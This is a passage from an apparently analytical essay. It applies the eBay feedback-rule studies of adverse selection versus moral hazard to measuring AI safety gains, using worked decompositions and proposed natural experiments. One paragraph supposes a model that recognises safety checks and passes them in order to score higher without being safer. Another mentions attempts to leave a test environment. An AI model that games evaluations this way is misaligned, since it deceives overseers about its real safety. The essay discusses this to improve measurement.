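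Karlan and Zinman point out that, even with perfect data, the comparison of offers would mix selection on fixed risk with selection on planned effort. Someone who already plans to make little effort may be more willing to accept a high rate, and the two kinds of selection could even cancel out. Similarly, an AI developer that refuses to offer a warranty may have a bad model, or it may plan to cut its monitoring after the sale.

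### Two studies of one rule change on eBay

Researchers can rarely randomise the terms of a whole market, but a sudden change in its rules can serve a similar purpose. Until May 2008, buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay could leave negative feedback about each other, and sellers used this to retaliate. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found that when a buyer of electronics left a negative or neutral rating first, the seller gave a negative or neutral rating back in 37% of cases, compared with 0.04% after a positive rating. From May 2008, eBay allowed sellers to leave only positive feedback, so buyers could complain without risking a negative rating in return.

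In electronics, the share of negative feedback fell by half, although one might have expected buyers to complain more. Either the bad sellers had lost business or the remaining sellers had become more careful. Two teams studied the change and disagreed about which effect was larger.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users who were selling in one of five categories in May 2007. They measured quality with a separate set of anonymous one-to-five-star ratings, which the new rule did not change. A given seller's average rating rose by 0.058 stars, from 4.706 to 4.764, which is roughly the difference between sellers at the 40th and 60th percentiles. Sellers previously below the median improved by 0.090 stars, and those above it by 0.032.

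About 1.2% of sellers left each month before the change, and the estimated increase afterward was only 0.04 percentage points. Poorly rated sellers were more likely to leave than highly rated ones, but this was also true before the change. Klein and colleagues also found no significant fall in the number of ratings that poor sellers received, which they used as a measure of sales. They concluded that the improvement came mainly from reduced moral hazard. In an earlier sample, most of the buyers' complaints were about things a seller could easily fix, such as poor communication, so it made sense for bad sellers to improve instead of leaving. But the estimate of exit is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to about a third in the monthly rate.

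Hui and colleagues used eBay's records of every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009. They treated a change in a seller's market share as selection and a change in its rate of bad outcomes as moral hazard. Comparing the three months before the rule with the three months after, they attributed to selection 75% to 77% of the total improvement as measured by low star ratings, 60% to 70% as measured by complaints, and 49% to 60% as measured by negative feedback.

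| | Klein and colleagues | Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers studied | About 15,000 users who were selling in May 2007 | All sellers of electronics |
| What counts as selection | Leaving eBay or selling less, beyond the existing trend | Any change in market share |
| Effect on sellers' conduct | Average rating up by 0.058 stars | 23% to 51% of the improvement |
| Effect of selection | None that was statistically significant | 49% to 77% of the improvement |

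Hui and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on the sample. Sellers who had been active for a year were less likely to leave than newer ones, so the other team may have missed some exits. In the full records, the exit rate did rise, by 16.5% on one definition of exit and 1.6% on another.

The definition of selection seems to matter more. When Hui and colleagues applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, they attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to selection, whereas Klein and colleagues had found no significant effect. A seller who goes from 100 sales a month to 20 has not left the market, but buyers meet that seller much less often. The basic version of the calculation assumes that market shares would have stayed the same without the rule. Poor sellers were already leaving faster than good ones, so some of the shift would have happened anyway. When the calculation adjusts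 for earlier trends, selection still accounts for at least 65% of the three-month improvement in electronics.

The result also depends on the period studied. When Hui and colleagues looked only at the first month and adjusted for trends, they attributed 90% to 94% of the fall in low ratings to selection. They suggest that buyers switch at once while sellers take longer to improve. Both studies support the claim that the remaining sellers became more careful. The size of the selection effect is much less certain, and neither team had a comparison group of sellers who remained under the old rules.

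A calculation based on existing sellers also leaves out newcomers. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) studied another change, in which eBay made its certificate for good sellers harder to get. More sellers entered afterwards, especially in markets where many existing sellers had lost the certificate. The newcomers included more very good and very bad sellers than before.

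### Dividing an improvement in AI safety

The eBay method could work for AI if researchers knew each developer's market share and the share of safety checks its models pass. Suppose developers A and B each have half the market. A's models pass 90% of the checks and B's pass 60%, so the average weighted by market share is 75%. A new rule then requires both developers to publish their results. Afterwards, A has 70% of the market and its models pass 92% of the checks, while B has 30% and its models pass 66%. The weighted average rises to 84.2%, a gain of 9.2 percentage points.

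With *s* for a developer's market share and *p* for its pass rate before the rule, and *s*′ and *p*′ for the same figures afterwards, the gain is:

Σ (*s*′ − *s*)*p* + Σ *s*′(*p*′ − *p*)

The first sum measures the effect of buyers switching between developers. If the pass rates had not changed, the average under the new market shares would have been 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%, so switching accounts for 6 points. The second sum measures improvement within each developer and adds 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 points.

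The split between improvement and switching depends on the order of the calculation. Measuring improvement at the old market shares attributes 4 points to improvement and the remaining 5.2 to switching. The two versions differ because B improved most while it was losing customers. A researcher should report both, as Hui and colleagues do.

Even the 3.2 points may not reflect extra safety work. Suppose B sells two equally popular models, one passing 50% of the checks and the other 70%. If the better model's share of B's sales rises from half to four fifths, B's average rises from 60% to 66% although neither model has changed. Only A's improvement, worth 1.4 points, could then be due to more effort. The rest comes from customers switching between existing models, so researchers need sales figures for each model as well as each developer.

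Researchers can also make the opposite error by treating every new version as a separate product. A developer that trains a safer replacement then appears to withdraw one product and introduce another, so the whole gain looks like selection, even if it came from months of additional safety work. Following developers over time and recording which models they retrain avoids this mistake.

Researchers must also estimate what would have happened without the rule. If better methods would have raised both pass rates by two points anyway, the rule's total effect is 7.2 points, not 9.2. Switching still accounts for 6 of those points, but improvement within developers accounts for only 1.2. The general fall in misalignment scores during 2025, which Rinehart attributes partly to competition, shows how large such a trend could be.

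### Why AI data are harder to interpret

The eBay studies could compare thousands of sellers, but three companies provide the models behind most AI deployments. More safety checks would measure each company's pass rate more precisely, but would not show what caused it to change. If A released a more capable model in the month the rule took effect, customers might have switched for that reason. Researchers could instead study the customers, who are far more numerous. They could randomly send the published results to some customers earlier than to others and see whether the first group switched sooner.

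The study period is hard to choose because new models arrive every few months. Customers can move to another provider within days, but safety work during training may not show up until the next model. A short study would exaggerate selection, much as the first month did on eBay. A longer study would cover several models and many unrelated changes. Developers may also respond to a rule when a government announces it, before it takes effect. eBay announced its change in January 2008 and introduced it in May, and Hui and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without the months in between.

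A model that recognises safety checks can score higher without being safer. Suppose B's new model behaves exactly like the old one in ordinary use, but recognises 15% of the checks and passes all of those. Its pass rate is then 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 60 = 66%, which accounts for B's entire improvement. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the old and new models the same unpublished checks and comparing the results with records of ordinary use. They would need access to models the developer had withdrawn.

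Severe failures are too rare for this method. A researcher would need about 37,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations to one in 2,000. For disasters that may never have happened, researchers have no cases to count. They can instead study precursors, such as attempts to leave a test environment, but a developer could reduce the precursors it measures without reducing the risk of disaster by as much.

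### Events and trials that could provide the evidence

Several recent or imminent changes could serve as natural experiments if developers released the right data.

| Event | Useful comparison | Data needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's new product liability rules, from December 2026 | Harms the rules cover, such as injuries, and harms they exclude, such as purely financial losses | Failures by type of harm and date of sale, and products withdrawn from the EU | The same safety work may reduce both types of harm |
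| The arrival of outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 | These two companies and developers without such evaluators | Results on the same unpublished tests, and staff time and computing power spent on safety | The companies chose to take part |
| The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 | OpenAI and its rivals, before and after | Monthly spending by each customer, and records of how each company contains its tests | Lawsuits and official scrutiny followed as well |
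| A future audit duty for developers above a certain size | Developers just above and just below the threshold | Sales, test results and safety spending from before the announcement | Few developers will be near the threshold |

The EU rules offer the clearest comparison because they change developers' incentive to prevent some harms but not others from the same product. If developers withdraw their riskiest products from Europe and leave the rest unchanged, the rules have worked through selection. If injuries caused by the remaining products fall but financial losses do not, developers have probably become more careful about the harms they must pay for.

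Incidents are harder to use as evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, a fall in OpenAI's sales would have suggested that customers had learned something about its products or how careful it was. Better containment would have suggested that OpenAI was making more effort, but customers, courts or governments could have prompted it. Researchers would need records from before July 2026 to tell whether OpenAI had already planned the improvements.

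A large buyer could get stronger evidence by running its own version of the South African experiment. Suppose a government department buys AI products from hundreds of small suppliers. It invites some, chosen at random, to bid on strict terms that require compensation for every failure, and others to bid on lenient terms. After suppliers have committed themselves, it relaxes the strict terms for half of those who accepted them. The results might look like this:

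| Terms the supplier accepted | Terms that finally applied | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 4% |
| Strict | Lenient | 7% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 12% |

In this invented example, suppliers in the last two rows face the same final terms, so the five-point gap between them comes from which suppliers were willing to accept the strict offer. Suppliers in the first two rows accepted the same offer, so the three-point gap between them comes from the incentive to avoid paying compensation. As with the loans, the five-point gap would reflect both suppliers that planned to skimp and suppliers that already had bad products.

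The timing of the trial determines which kind of effort it measures. If suppliers have already finished their models when they bid, the strict terms can affect only monitoring, updates and repairs. To learn whether strict terms change training, the department would have to reveal the final terms after suppliers have signed but before they start training, and then wait for the finished models.
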